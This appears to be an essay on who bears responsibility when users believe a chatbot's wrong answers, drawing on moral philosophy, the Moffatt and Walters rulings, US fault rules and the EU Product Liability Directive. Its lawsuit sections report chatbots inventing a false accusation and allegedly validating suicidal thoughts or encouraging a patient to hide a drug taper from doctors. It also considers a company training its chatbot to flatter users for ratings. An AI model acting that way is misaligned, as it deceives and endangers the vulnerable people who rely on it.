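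This argument depends on a principle that Scanlon (1988), in *The Significance of Choice*, calls the Forfeiture View, which holds that people who knowingly pass up a safe option cannot complain about the harm that follows. He imagines a town that has to move hazardous waste. Officials fence the site, cover the trucks and warn everyone to stay indoors. One man never hears the warnings and goes for his usual walk. A woman hears them but climbs the fence out of curiosity. Both suffer lung damage. The town did all it reasonably could for each of them, but only the woman seems to have given up her right to complain.

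Scanlon nevertheless rejects the Forfeiture View. He thinks the woman has no complaint because the town gave her a choice under good conditions and protected her in other ways too. Her decision to climb the fence does not by itself cancel what others owe her. Another resident hears the warnings, forgets them and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by. He never chose the risk, but he has no complaint either if the town did enough to warn and protect him. Scanlon adds that people know they often choose badly, so they can reasonably want some protection against their own mistakes.

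On this account, a warning relieves the developer only if it is part of doing enough for people in the user's position. Scanlon thinks we should consider what people are likely to choose as well as what they could choose. A notice that most people ignore therefore protects them poorly, even if anyone could follow it. The disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' experiment led people to accept fewer wrong answers, so notices do give some protection.

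How much protection is enough depends on the stakes. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), Scanlon says a gym that is closing may give away the shoes in a member's locker if it told him to collect them and he forgot. But clicking "Agree" on unread terms wouldn't oblige someone to hand over half his income for life, because he had no reason to expect such a term. Scanlon thinks perhaps only explicit and deliberate consent is enough when so much is at stake. A small notice under the chat box may therefore be enough when a mistake would ruin some pancakes, but not when it could cause a heart attack.

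### The case for holding the developer responsible

Developers build chatbots to answer questions in fluent sentences, often train them on ratings that favour confident replies, and promote them as useful sources of information. These choices encourage people to believe the answers, so developers should expect them to. Developers can also learn from published research that many users don't check the answers, and from their own tests roughly how often the model is wrong and on which topics. An ordinary user knows much less about the model's errors.

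The developer can also often prevent errors more cheaply than users can. Suppose a million people a year ask a chatbot about ibuprofen and aspirin, and calling a pharmacist to check the answer would cost each of them £5 in time and trouble, or £5 million in total. If the developer could correct the answer for £100,000, leaving the checking to users would be wasteful, and dangerous because some wouldn't do it. The comparison changes if a user takes another medicine and hasn't mentioned it. She can mention it in seconds, while the developer can only train the chatbot to ask.

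The usual division of responsibility for machines also counts against a developer's relying on a vague notice. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, says that an operating manual transfers control of a machine from its maker to its operator by specifying how it will behave. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

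A notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" gives the user little control, because she still doesn't know when to expect them. A warning that the model is often wrong about drug combinations that include aspirin would be much more useful, and she would have less to complain about if she ignored it.

These arguments show that the developer has a strong duty to prevent errors, but not that the user did nothing wrong. She still had good reason to call the pharmacist, even if the developer could have solved the problem for everyone with less effort.

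### Is blame a fixed sum?

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". On this view, the blame a user deserves need not reduce the developer's. Suppose two assassins shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each is fully responsible for his death, though neither is solely responsible, and neither can excuse himself by pointing to the other.

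The chatbot case is different because the harm required both the wrong answer and the user's failure to check it. Kiener discusses a similar case involving a self-driving car. Carol designed software that speeds the car up on clear roads but sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.

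Philosophers disagree about how much responsibility each person bears in such cases, partly because they disagree about causation. If causing something means transferring energy to it, Carol and Dan each supplied only part of what was needed. If it means making a difference to whether something happens, each made the full difference, because either could have prevented the crash by acting differently.

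But if Carol is only partly responsible, that is because her software was only part of the cause, not because Dan deserves blame. Her software would have contributed just as much if Dan had bought the tyres on the advice of a mechanic he had good reason to trust.

The same reasoning applies to two users who believe the same wrong answer and suffer the same harm. One was careless, and the other was feverish and alone at three in the morning. The feverish user deserves less blame, but the developer deserves the same blame in both cases because it released the same model to both users with the same knowledge of its errors. Blame is therefore not a fixed sum divided between user and developer.

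A careless user seems to have a weaker complaint, because she had a better chance to avoid the harm. That part of the argument for making her bear the harm holds up, but it doesn't make the developer's conduct any less careless.

### A swindler, a map-maker and a contradictory warning

A man sells coloured water as a cure for arthritis and later protests that no sensible person would have believed him. His customer may have been foolish, but that doesn't make him less guilty, and he is worse if he chose her because she was gullible. This counts against any general rule that people who believe carelessly have no complaint. Unlike the swindler, though, developers usually don't want people to believe something false. A developer would be more like him if it knew its chatbot was flattering people into false beliefs and left it that way because they kept coming back.

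Simple carelessness is a closer comparison. Suppose a map-maker ignores a report that a bridge has collapsed and prints the road as open. A driver following the map misses a large "bridge closed" sign because he is looking at his phone, and he drives into the river. An injured passenger would have a complaint against both of them, and neither could excuse himself by blaming the other. If the driver is also hurt, his complaint against the map-maker is weaker because he missed a clear warning. But the driver's inattention doesn't make the map-maker any less careless.

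Warnings count for less when the product contradicts them. Suppose the chatbot tells the user, "This is completely safe, and you don't need to ask your pharmacist," above a notice to check important information. People normally give more weight to a specific statement about their own situation than to a general one, so she could reasonably think the notice was meant for other questions. Similarly, a shop can't rely on a permanent "slippery floor" sign if an employee has just told a customer the floor is dry.

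Advertising can create the same conflict. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow considers weapons that choose their own targets. He suggests that if manufacturers have clearly disclosed that a weapon may attack the wrong target, those who send it into battle assume the responsibility. But he finds it peculiar to treat weapons advertised as "smart" like artillery shells that may land off target. Similarly, a company that advertises its chatbot as an expert adviser can't reasonably expect users to ignore the advertising and believe the small print that tells them not to rely on it.

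### When a user's choice breaks the chain

Sometimes the user's choice relieves the developer of responsibility for the harm, even though the chatbot's mistake came first. People often describe such a choice as breaking the chain of responsibility. A sensible test is whether the user responded in a way the product invited or made an independent decision, clearly understanding the risk.

The product encourages users to believe a plain "yes", so a user who does so, even carelessly, doesn't relieve the developer of responsibility. Suppose instead that the chatbot corrects itself, explains how ibuprofen can interfere with aspirin and links to the NHS page. The user reads the page, decides that relief from her back pain is worth the risk, and takes both medicines. She is like another of Scanlon's townspeople, who carefully weighs the danger from the waste against an outdoor project she cares greatly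 about and decides to go out. Neither is necessarily foolish, but each has made her own decision.

Responsibility is less clear in other situations. A user who keeps asking until she gets a "yes" has sought out the wrong answer, but a developer can foresee that people will do this and could make the chatbot's answers more consistent. In *Mata v. Avianca*, ChatGPT's invented cases help explain the lawyers' first submission, but the lawyers themselves chose to stand by those cases when challenged.

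A chatbot can also give someone a false belief without causing harm. If the user had taken the tablets before she asked, the wrong answer would not have contributed to her heart attack. She could still deserve criticism for believing it, and the developer could still deserve blame for leaving a known error in place. Neither judgement would make the developer responsible for the heart attack.

### Does it matter that the developer profits?

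A company can profit from people's reliance without doing wrong, as pharmacists do. A charity that gave away a carelessly made chatbot would be as much to blame as a company that sold one. Profit matters more when it explains the carelessness. Since users in Sharma and colleagues' study tended to rate risky conversations highly, a company that trained its chatbot to earn high ratings might profit from misplaced trust. If it knew this and carried on, it would deserve more blame than a company that had made an honest mistake.

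Profit also affects who should bear the losses from errors that no one could have prevented at a reasonable cost. It is fair to ask a company that earns money from millions of people's reliance to cover some of the losses that reliance predictably causes, even if the company has done nothing wrong.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias worries that people may be unable to predict or control what a learning machine does, so that nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. He calls this the responsibility gap. In one of his examples, an office lift that adjusts itself to the building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, so its maker could not have predicted the delay. Matthias adds that machines learning by trial and error have to make some mistakes to improve.

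Sparrow raises a similar problem about weapons. He argues that the more independently a weapon chooses its targets, the less fair it is to hold its programmers responsible, just as we don't hold parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home. Eventually it also becomes unfair to hold the commanding officer responsible. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, so he considers it wrong to use a weapon if nobody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

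Chatbots fit this description only in part. No one can tell what a model will say about aspirin by inspecting its connections, but its developer can ask it about aspirin thousands of times before releasing it. Matthias doubts that such statistics settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not rule out an error.

But a developer can be responsible for an error without foreseeing exactly which error will occur. A bottling plant that knows one bottle in every 1,000 is cracked, but not which one, is at fault if it doesn't inspect the bottles. A developer that knows its model often gets drug interactions wrong can likewise be at fault for releasing it without safeguards. Matthias himself allows that a maker might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

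The responsibility gap is more plausible when a developer has tested its model carefully and an error appears that nobody could reasonably have expected. Kiener argues that people are responsible even then. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. The child's parents may ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer. Kiener holds that anyone who causes a harm they were obliged to guard against is answerable for it, even if they were not at fault. Because many people help to build, test and run an AI system, he concludes that there is an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap.

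This closes only part of the gap. An engineer who honestly explains what went wrong has answered for the error, but if she was as careful as she should have been, her explanation also shows that she isn't to blame. Kiener's argument still means that a developer can't refuse to explain an error just because the model was unpredictable or the user was careless.

### Can the assistant share the responsibility?

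People could also try to fill the gap in responsibility by blaming the assistant. Sparrow imagines docking an intelligent machine's wages, restraining it or destroying it. He argues that none of this would be punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that mattered morally, so that we would have to feel we had seriously wronged it if we later learned it was innocent. He doubts that machines will ever meet this condition.

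Retraining a model that gave bad advice about aspirin repairs it but doesn't punish it. When a company says that "the AI made a mistake", it may be correct about the cause, but it hasn't said who should have prevented it. Sparrow and Flenady quote Carissa Véliz, who would look for blame among the people who designed the system, commissioned it or were supposed to supervise it. Even if future assistants could bear responsibility, this wouldn't automatically reduce the developer's, because there isn't a fixed amount of blame to divide.

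### The deployer's position

Sparrow's point about disclosed limitations applies better to deployers than to ordinary users. Suppose the developer warns a pharmacy chain that the chatbot gets combinations with aspirin wrong, and the chain then puts the chatbot on its website. The chain knows many of its customers take aspirin, and it has pharmacists who can test the answers. It could have the chatbot refer questions about aspirin to them. The chain's reputation also gives customers a reason to trust the chatbot, because they expect a pharmacy's advice about medicines to be sound.

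If the chain does nothing, it deserves serious blame, and the warning counts in the developer's favour. But the developer still bears some blame if it knows that customers routinely ignore such warnings and it could easily correct the error itself. If the developer concealed the problem, the chain has a better excuse, though it should still have tested the chatbot before using it to give patients medical advice. A small shop that uses the same chatbot to answer questions about its opening hours couldn't reasonably be expected to test it on drug interactions, but it could limit the chatbot to questions about the shop.

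### Preventing errors and paying for them

The user's carelessness can reduce what the developer pays without making its conduct any better, because compensation is usually a fixed sum and blame isn't. If her heart attack costs her £12,000 in lost wages, she shouldn't receive £12,000 from each of the developer and the pharmacy chain, even if both are fully to blame. A fair division might have each company pay £4,500 and leave her with £3,000 of the loss because she was careless, though courts and legislatures have their own rules for dividing such losses.

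Blame and the duty to compensate also do not always go together. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* points out that a person can be responsible for an outcome without having a duty to compensate anyone for it. Conversely, a company might owe compensation under an insurance scheme without being at fault. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

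The duty to prevent errors can't be divided the way a payment can. The developer should correct the answer about aspirin even if the pharmacy chain ought to block the question and the user ought to call a pharmacist, because each of them may fail to do so. User carelessness can affect which errors the developer should fix first. *Scanlon on substantive responsibility* (Voorhoeve, 2007) describes a common judgement that preventing harms people can't avoid by choosing well should take priority over preventing harms they can. The developer should fix both kinds of error, but on this view a dangerous answer that most users can't check should come before an equally dangerous one that a linked page plainly contradicts.

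Scanlon adds that the woman who climbed the fence has had all the protection from the waste that she was entitled to, but that she doesn't lose her right to treatment or rescue for that reason alone. Similarly, a user who ignored every warning may have little claim to compensation. But if the developer discovers the error while the user is still taking both medicines, and it can contact her, it should tell her to call her doctor.

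## How courts and statutes divide the responsibility

If the user with the sore back sued the developer over her heart attack, the company would probably argue that she should not have believed its chatbot. In court, this argument can defeat a claim, reduce the damages or make no difference, depending on the kind of claim and who relied on the answer. Two early rulings reached opposite results, one in a case about a customer who believed a chatbot and the other in a case about a journalist who did not.

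### A bereavement fare in British Columbia

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to another page of the site, which stated that customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid full price for flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction within days. Air Canada refused, though an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

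In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated the dispute as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Moffatt had shown all of this.

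Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. When Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page, Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another, or why they should trust the page more than the chatbot. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them.

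He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (The fares and charges listed in the decision actually differ by $670.88, because it contains two $10 errors in addition.)

By the rule for checking, Moffatt should probably have opened the link. With about $650 at stake, even a 1 in 500 chance of catching an error would justify a dollar's worth of time. The legal test of reasonable reliance was less demanding and let a customer take the airline's word about its own refunds. That seems fair because Air Canada controlled both statements and could easily have made them agree. The decision does not discuss whether Moffatt's failure to open the link should reduce the award.

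The ruling does not bind other courts. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The decision is therefore a better guide to cases about a company's statements about its own policies than to cases about a general-purpose chatbot's medical advice.

### A false accusation in Georgia

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, editor of the gun news site AmmoLand.com, used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, describes what happened. ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages Riehl pasted in. When he gave it a link to the complaint, it replied that it could not open web pages. He tried twice more, and it produced a summary in which the foundation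 accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling its money.

ChatGPT invented the accusation. When Riehl asked for news reports, it replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021, before the lawsuit began. He established within about an hour and a half that the summary was false, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, which roughly means harming someone's reputation with a false statement of fact to another person. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Riehl had misused ChatGPT despite its warnings. Judge Tracie Cason refused in a one-page order, as Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* reported. But in May 2025 she granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ended the case without a trial, for three independent reasons.

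The judge's first reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts" about Walters. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT gave made-up answers. He had also seen repeated disclaimers, as well as replies stating that ChatGPT could not open the link or see anything from the relevant period.

Walters had argued that OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a research tool and that users reasonably expect research tools to give facts. In his brief, quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, he asked the court to leave that question to a jury. The argument is good for ordinary users but weaker for Riehl, who had many reasons for doubt.

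The second reason was that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. His lawyer told the court that "a prudent man" would not release a system that invents false statements about people, the ABA Journal reported. Cason answered that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Otherwise OpenAI would be strictly liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently and did not rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading".

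Cason also classed Walters as a public figure, as OpenAI had argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024). American law therefore also required him to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it, and he had no evidence of this. Her third reason was that he could recover no damages because he had conceded that he suffered no actual loss.

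*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the lawsuit "terrible" but raises two worries about the ruling. The first is that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, nobody could win one over a chatbot's output. This is less of a worry if later courts notice how much Cason relied on Riehl's particular experience. The second is that if courts judge care by industry practice, a company as large as OpenAI largely sets the standard for its own conduct. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) expects that as people come to trust chatbots more, it may become harder to assume that readers doubt them.

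AEI defends the outcome, arguing that it encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to verify what they read. But a disclaimer protects only the person who reads it. Walters could not check the summary before Riehl saw it, so the warnings would not have protected him if Riehl had ignored them and believed it.

### Why the results differ

| | *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | *Walters v. OpenAI* |
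|---|---|---|
| Defendant | Deployer | Developer |
| Subject of the false statement | The deployer's own refund policy | Someone other than the user |
| Who read it | The claimant | A journalist |
| Did the reader believe it? | Yes | No |
| Who claimed to be harmed | The reader | The person described |
| Legal claim | Negligent misrepresentation | Defamation |
| Reasons for doubt | A link to a page with the correct rule | Disclaimers, past errors and contradictions in the chat |
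| Loss | $650.88 | None |

The rulings are consistent. Moffatt's claim depended on his having believed the chatbot, so the tribunal had to decide whether believing it was reasonable. Walters had not relied on any chatbot output, and the court considered Riehl's doubts because they affected how a reader like Riehl would understand the output.

Different facts could have changed either result. Moffatt's reliance would have been harder to defend if Air Canada's chatbot had told him to confirm the refund rule on the linked page before booking. Walters would have had a real loss if Riehl had believed the accusation and persuaded a sponsor to drop Walters's programme, but Walters would still have had to prove fault.

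### Other claims over false statements

Some later claimants say that people did believe the AI. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that Google's AI search summaries falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result. If it can prove this, its case will avoid two of Walters's main weaknesses. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta the same year over statements by its AI that linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled, so no court decided whether it was liable.

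Someone who asks a German court to stop a false statement generally needn't prove negligence or financial loss, so the reasons Walters lost would matter much less there. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, at the request of the campaign group Campact. Grok had stated on the social network X that Campact received tax money, which the group denied, and the court treated the statement as xAI's own.

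An English claimant would face a different obstacle, because the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation. Tedone thinks this would be hard to show if the only person who saw the statement didn't believe it. She also notes that English courts haven't yet decided who counts as the publisher of an AI's statement.

### How a claimant's own fault reduces damages

A claim for misrepresentation usually fails unless the claimant's reliance was reasonable. In an ordinary negligence claim, courts can consider the claimant's own carelessness when they set the damages. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, which Maryland, Virginia and a few other American states still use, a claimant whose carelessness contributed to the harm normally recovers nothing. Most states now use comparative fault, which reduces the damages by the claimant's share of the fault.

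In California, which uses "pure" comparative fault, even a claimant who is 90% at fault can recover 10% of their damages. Georgia uses a "modified" version, in which a claimant who is at least 50% at fault recovers nothing.

Suppose the user's heart attack costs her $200,000. In one version of the case, a jury assigns 30% of the fault to her, 50% to the developer and 20% to the pharmacy chain that offered the chatbot. In another, the jury finds that she ignored clearer warnings and assigns 60% to her, 30% to the developer and 10% to the chain.

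| Rule | She is 30% at fault | She is 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |
| Pure comparative fault (California) | $140,000 | $80,000 |
| Modified comparative fault (Georgia) | $140,000 | $0 |

In the first version, California's rule would make the developer's share $100,000 and the chain's $40,000. Under Georgia's rule, she would receive $102,000 if she were 49% at fault and nothing if she were 50% at fault.

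The victim can also be someone other than the chatbot's user. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes a suit over a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. The suit alleges that ChatGPT worsened his mental health crisis and encouraged him. His mother wasn't the one using the chatbot, so any credulity on his part was not her fault, but a court could still hold him partly responsible for her death.

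### Warnings, design and misuse

Under American product law, a manufacturer must generally warn users about dangers it knows or should know about, unless they are obvious. A warning has to be specific enough to help, and a general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes may not be specific enough. The claimant must normally also show that a better warning would have prevented the harm, which would be difficult for someone who ignored every notice she saw. A warning doesn't always excuse a dangerous design if the company could reasonably have made the product safer.

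In *Walters*, Cason treated the disclaimers mainly as evidence of how Riehl would understand the output and that OpenAI had taken care. Her ruling therefore does not establish that the same disclaimers would adequately warn someone asking about medicines.

*Raine v. OpenAI* raises questions of both design and misuse. Matt and Maria Raine sued in California in 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT validated his self-destructive thoughts and encouraged him to take his own life. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes their complaint, which calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide.

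OpenAI denies the allegations and, in its answer to the complaint, attributes any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*, the company's defense rests partly on his violations of ChatGPT's rules. OpenAI also says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

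The misuse defence depends largely on what OpenAI could foresee. Manufacturers are generally expected to allow for some predictable misuse, so banning a use doesn't make it unforeseeable. If the monitoring system did flag Adam's messages repeatedly, OpenAI will have trouble arguing that it couldn't have expected such conversations. If ChatGPT did direct him to sources of help more than 100 times, that would support OpenAI's claim that it took precautions, but the court would still have to consider what else ChatGPT told him. California judges a child's carelessness by what a reasonable child of the same age and experience would do, which makes it harder to blame a 16-year-old than an adult.

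A newer suit is closer to the case of the user with the sore back. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her seizure medicine. Her parents sued OpenAI that October, alleging that ChatGPT had planned how she would reduce her dose and had at times encouraged her to hide the plan from her doctors. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* cites a *New York Times* review of her chats, which found that she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times.

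OpenAI could argue that these concerns show she understood the risk. Her parents could answer that she kept raising the concerns with a system that sometimes reassured her. Under comparative fault, a court could accept both arguments and divide the damages.

The parents also object to how OpenAI designed its models. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they say the company's published rules treat copyright protection as a limit that users cannot override but give less force to guidance on medical advice. If so, OpenAI knew how to write a firmer rule, though the parents must still show that such a rule would have prevented their daughter's death. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it had since withdrawn the model. No court had ruled on the allegations when these reports appeared. KQED's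 *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that families were still pursuing claims against the company in San Francisco in December 2026.

Another group of lawsuits concerns a duty to warn people other than the user. Psychotherapists may have to alert the authorities when a patient makes a credible threat of violence. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in federal court in November that it should not have the same duty. A ruling in OpenAI's favor would not settle what the company must tell users about its product's errors.

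### State law and consumer protection

American states have begun to limit one of the arguments Air Canada made. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence of other people's fault. A developer sued by the user with the sore back could not blame the chatbot, but it could cite her failure to phone a pharmacist. Utah's narrower rule bars a company from defending certain breaches of consumer law by arguing that generative AI made the statement.

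State attorneys general are also using older consumer laws. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), these eight states allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger.

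Suits of this kind usually focus on how a company presented its product to the public. A state often doesn't have to prove that a particular person reasonably believed a particular answer, so a user's carelessness is a much weaker defence than it would be if that user had sued.

### The European Union's new Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the European Union's product liability rules from 1985. Member states must write it into national law, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that a product was defective and caused their harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

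The Directive expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. If a company substantially modifies a product, the new rules can apply even if the original version predates them. This matters for chatbots because developers update them often.

It is less clear whether the rules cover a wrong answer. The Directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, giving the content of media files and e-books as examples. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

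A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer about aspirin is information, just like the newspaper's advice. The user could reply that she is complaining about the software, which produces dangerous answers when people use it as intended. Her argument seems stronger, because a newspaper only carries advice that someone wrote, while a chatbot's design and training determine what it tells her. But the Court of Justice has not settled the point, and a court could distinguish a faulty system from a single false sentence.

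If the Directive applies, a disclaimer gives the developer limited protection. Courts must consider how a company presents its product and how people can reasonably be expected to use it, including some foreseeable misuse. The preamble adds that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and companies cannot use contract terms to exclude their liability to an injured person.

Under Article 13, a court may still reduce or remove the company's liability if the injured person's fault and the defect both caused the damage. The Directive sets no percentages, so national courts must decide how much an unopened link or an ignored warning should count. The same article does not let a company reduce what it owes an injured person because someone else also contributed to the harm. Even if the pharmacy chain should have tested the chatbot, the developer would owe her the same amount,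 though it might be able to recover some of the money from the chain.

Neither Moffatt nor Walters could have used these rules, because the Directive does not cover harm to reputation or a purely financial loss such as the price of a plane ticket. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data.

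## What the assistant owes a user who trusts too readily

Courts get involved only after an answer has done harm, but developers have to decide in advance how an assistant should answer people who will probably believe whatever it says. If Sparrow and Flenady are right that nobody can hold a machine responsible, an assistant can't literally owe anyone anything. But people can still set a standard for its answers and expect the developer to meet it. Some would raise that standard because so many users don't check its answers, while others think a higher standard would do more harm than good.

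### The argument from predictable trust

Suppose two customers ask a pharmacist the same question. One is a nurse who will look up the answer herself. The other has told him that she always does what he says. If he answers from memory and gets it wrong, the nurse will probably notice and the other customer won't. He should be careful with both, but he has more reason to look up the answer for the customer who won't check it. Similarly, drivers slow down near a school because they know that some children don't look before they cross, even though they should.

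An assistant can adapt the rule for checking to decide which precautions to take. Suppose a precaution, such as searching a drug database before answering, lowers the chance of a wrong answer by *r*. If a share *a* of users would act on a wrong answer, and each would lose *L*, the precaution saves *r* × *a* × *L* per answer on average. For example, suppose a precaution costs £10 and lowers the error rate by four percentage points, and a user who acts on a wrong answer loses £1,000. The precaution saves £8 if one user in five would act on a wrong answer and £32 if four in five would, so it is worth taking only in the second case.

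Trusting users are also easier to mislead with true statements. An assistant might tell the user with the sore back that millions of people take ibuprofen and millions take low-dose aspirin. A careful reader would notice that this doesn't cover taking them together, but a trusting one might take both. An assistant that never searched for a warning could also truthfully say, "I found no warning about this combination." A speaker who can foresee that a listener will be misled isn't excused because each statement was accurate.

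*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, draws on a similar idea in philosophy that people who invite others' trust, or whom others depend on for knowledge, should be sincere, honest and conscientious. Being conscientious includes recognising the limits of one's own expertise.

A user who believes each answer exactly as firmly as the assistant states it will have calibrated trust only if the assistant's wording is calibrated. She will be overconfident when the assistant overstates its confidence and will doubt good answers when it understates it, so sounding more cautious is not always better.

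### The case against heavier duties

Telling a user how well supported an answer is leaves the choice with her. The objection that heavier duties are paternalistic, because they take decisions away from adult users, therefore applies only to withholding information or steering people's choices. OpenAI recognises this danger in its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

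Heavier duties could also make useful answers harder to find among the warnings. If an assistant adds "check this with a pharmacist" to every answer about medicines, the warning can't help the user pick out the wrong ones, because it appears on right and wrong answers alike. Suppose instead that 5% of the answers are wrong, and the assistant marks 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones as doubtful. About 39% of the marked answers would then be wrong, compared with about 2% of the rest. The user would see the mark on only about 8% of answers, so she might still pay attention to it.

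Longer explanations have drawbacks too. Marchal and colleagues note that users may find extra context irrelevant or pedantic. They also cite research in which people either ignored complex explanations or trusted a system more just because it gave one.

A third worry is that people will check less if assistants become more careful. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong and users catch half of the errors, so they are misled 2.5% of the time. If more care cuts the error rate to 1% and users stop checking altogether, they will be misled only 1% of the time. But if it cuts the rate only to 3%, they will be misled more often than before.

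People might also lose the ability to reason for themselves, though Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that this could take years to appear and would be hard to measure. They suggest that assistants support people's reasoning instead of replacing it. For example, if a student wants that kind of help, an assistant might ask what she thinks of her essay's structure before offering to write the essay. This makes sense for someone who is trying to learn, but someone in pain who asks about two medicines mainly needs the answer.

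These objections are good reasons not to add more warnings or make users work for every answer. They are much weaker against a duty for the assistant to state its confidence accurately and disclose what it has and hasn't checked. The argument from predictable trust mainly supports that duty.

### What developers have committed themselves to

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions give no explicit guidance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI also wants its models to strengthen people's ability to understand and choose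 for themselves, and to do work that people can rely on.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in August the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The second change matters when a user asks how much ibuprofen she can take with her aspirin. She is assuming that the combination is safe, and an assistant that only gives a dose accepts that assumption.

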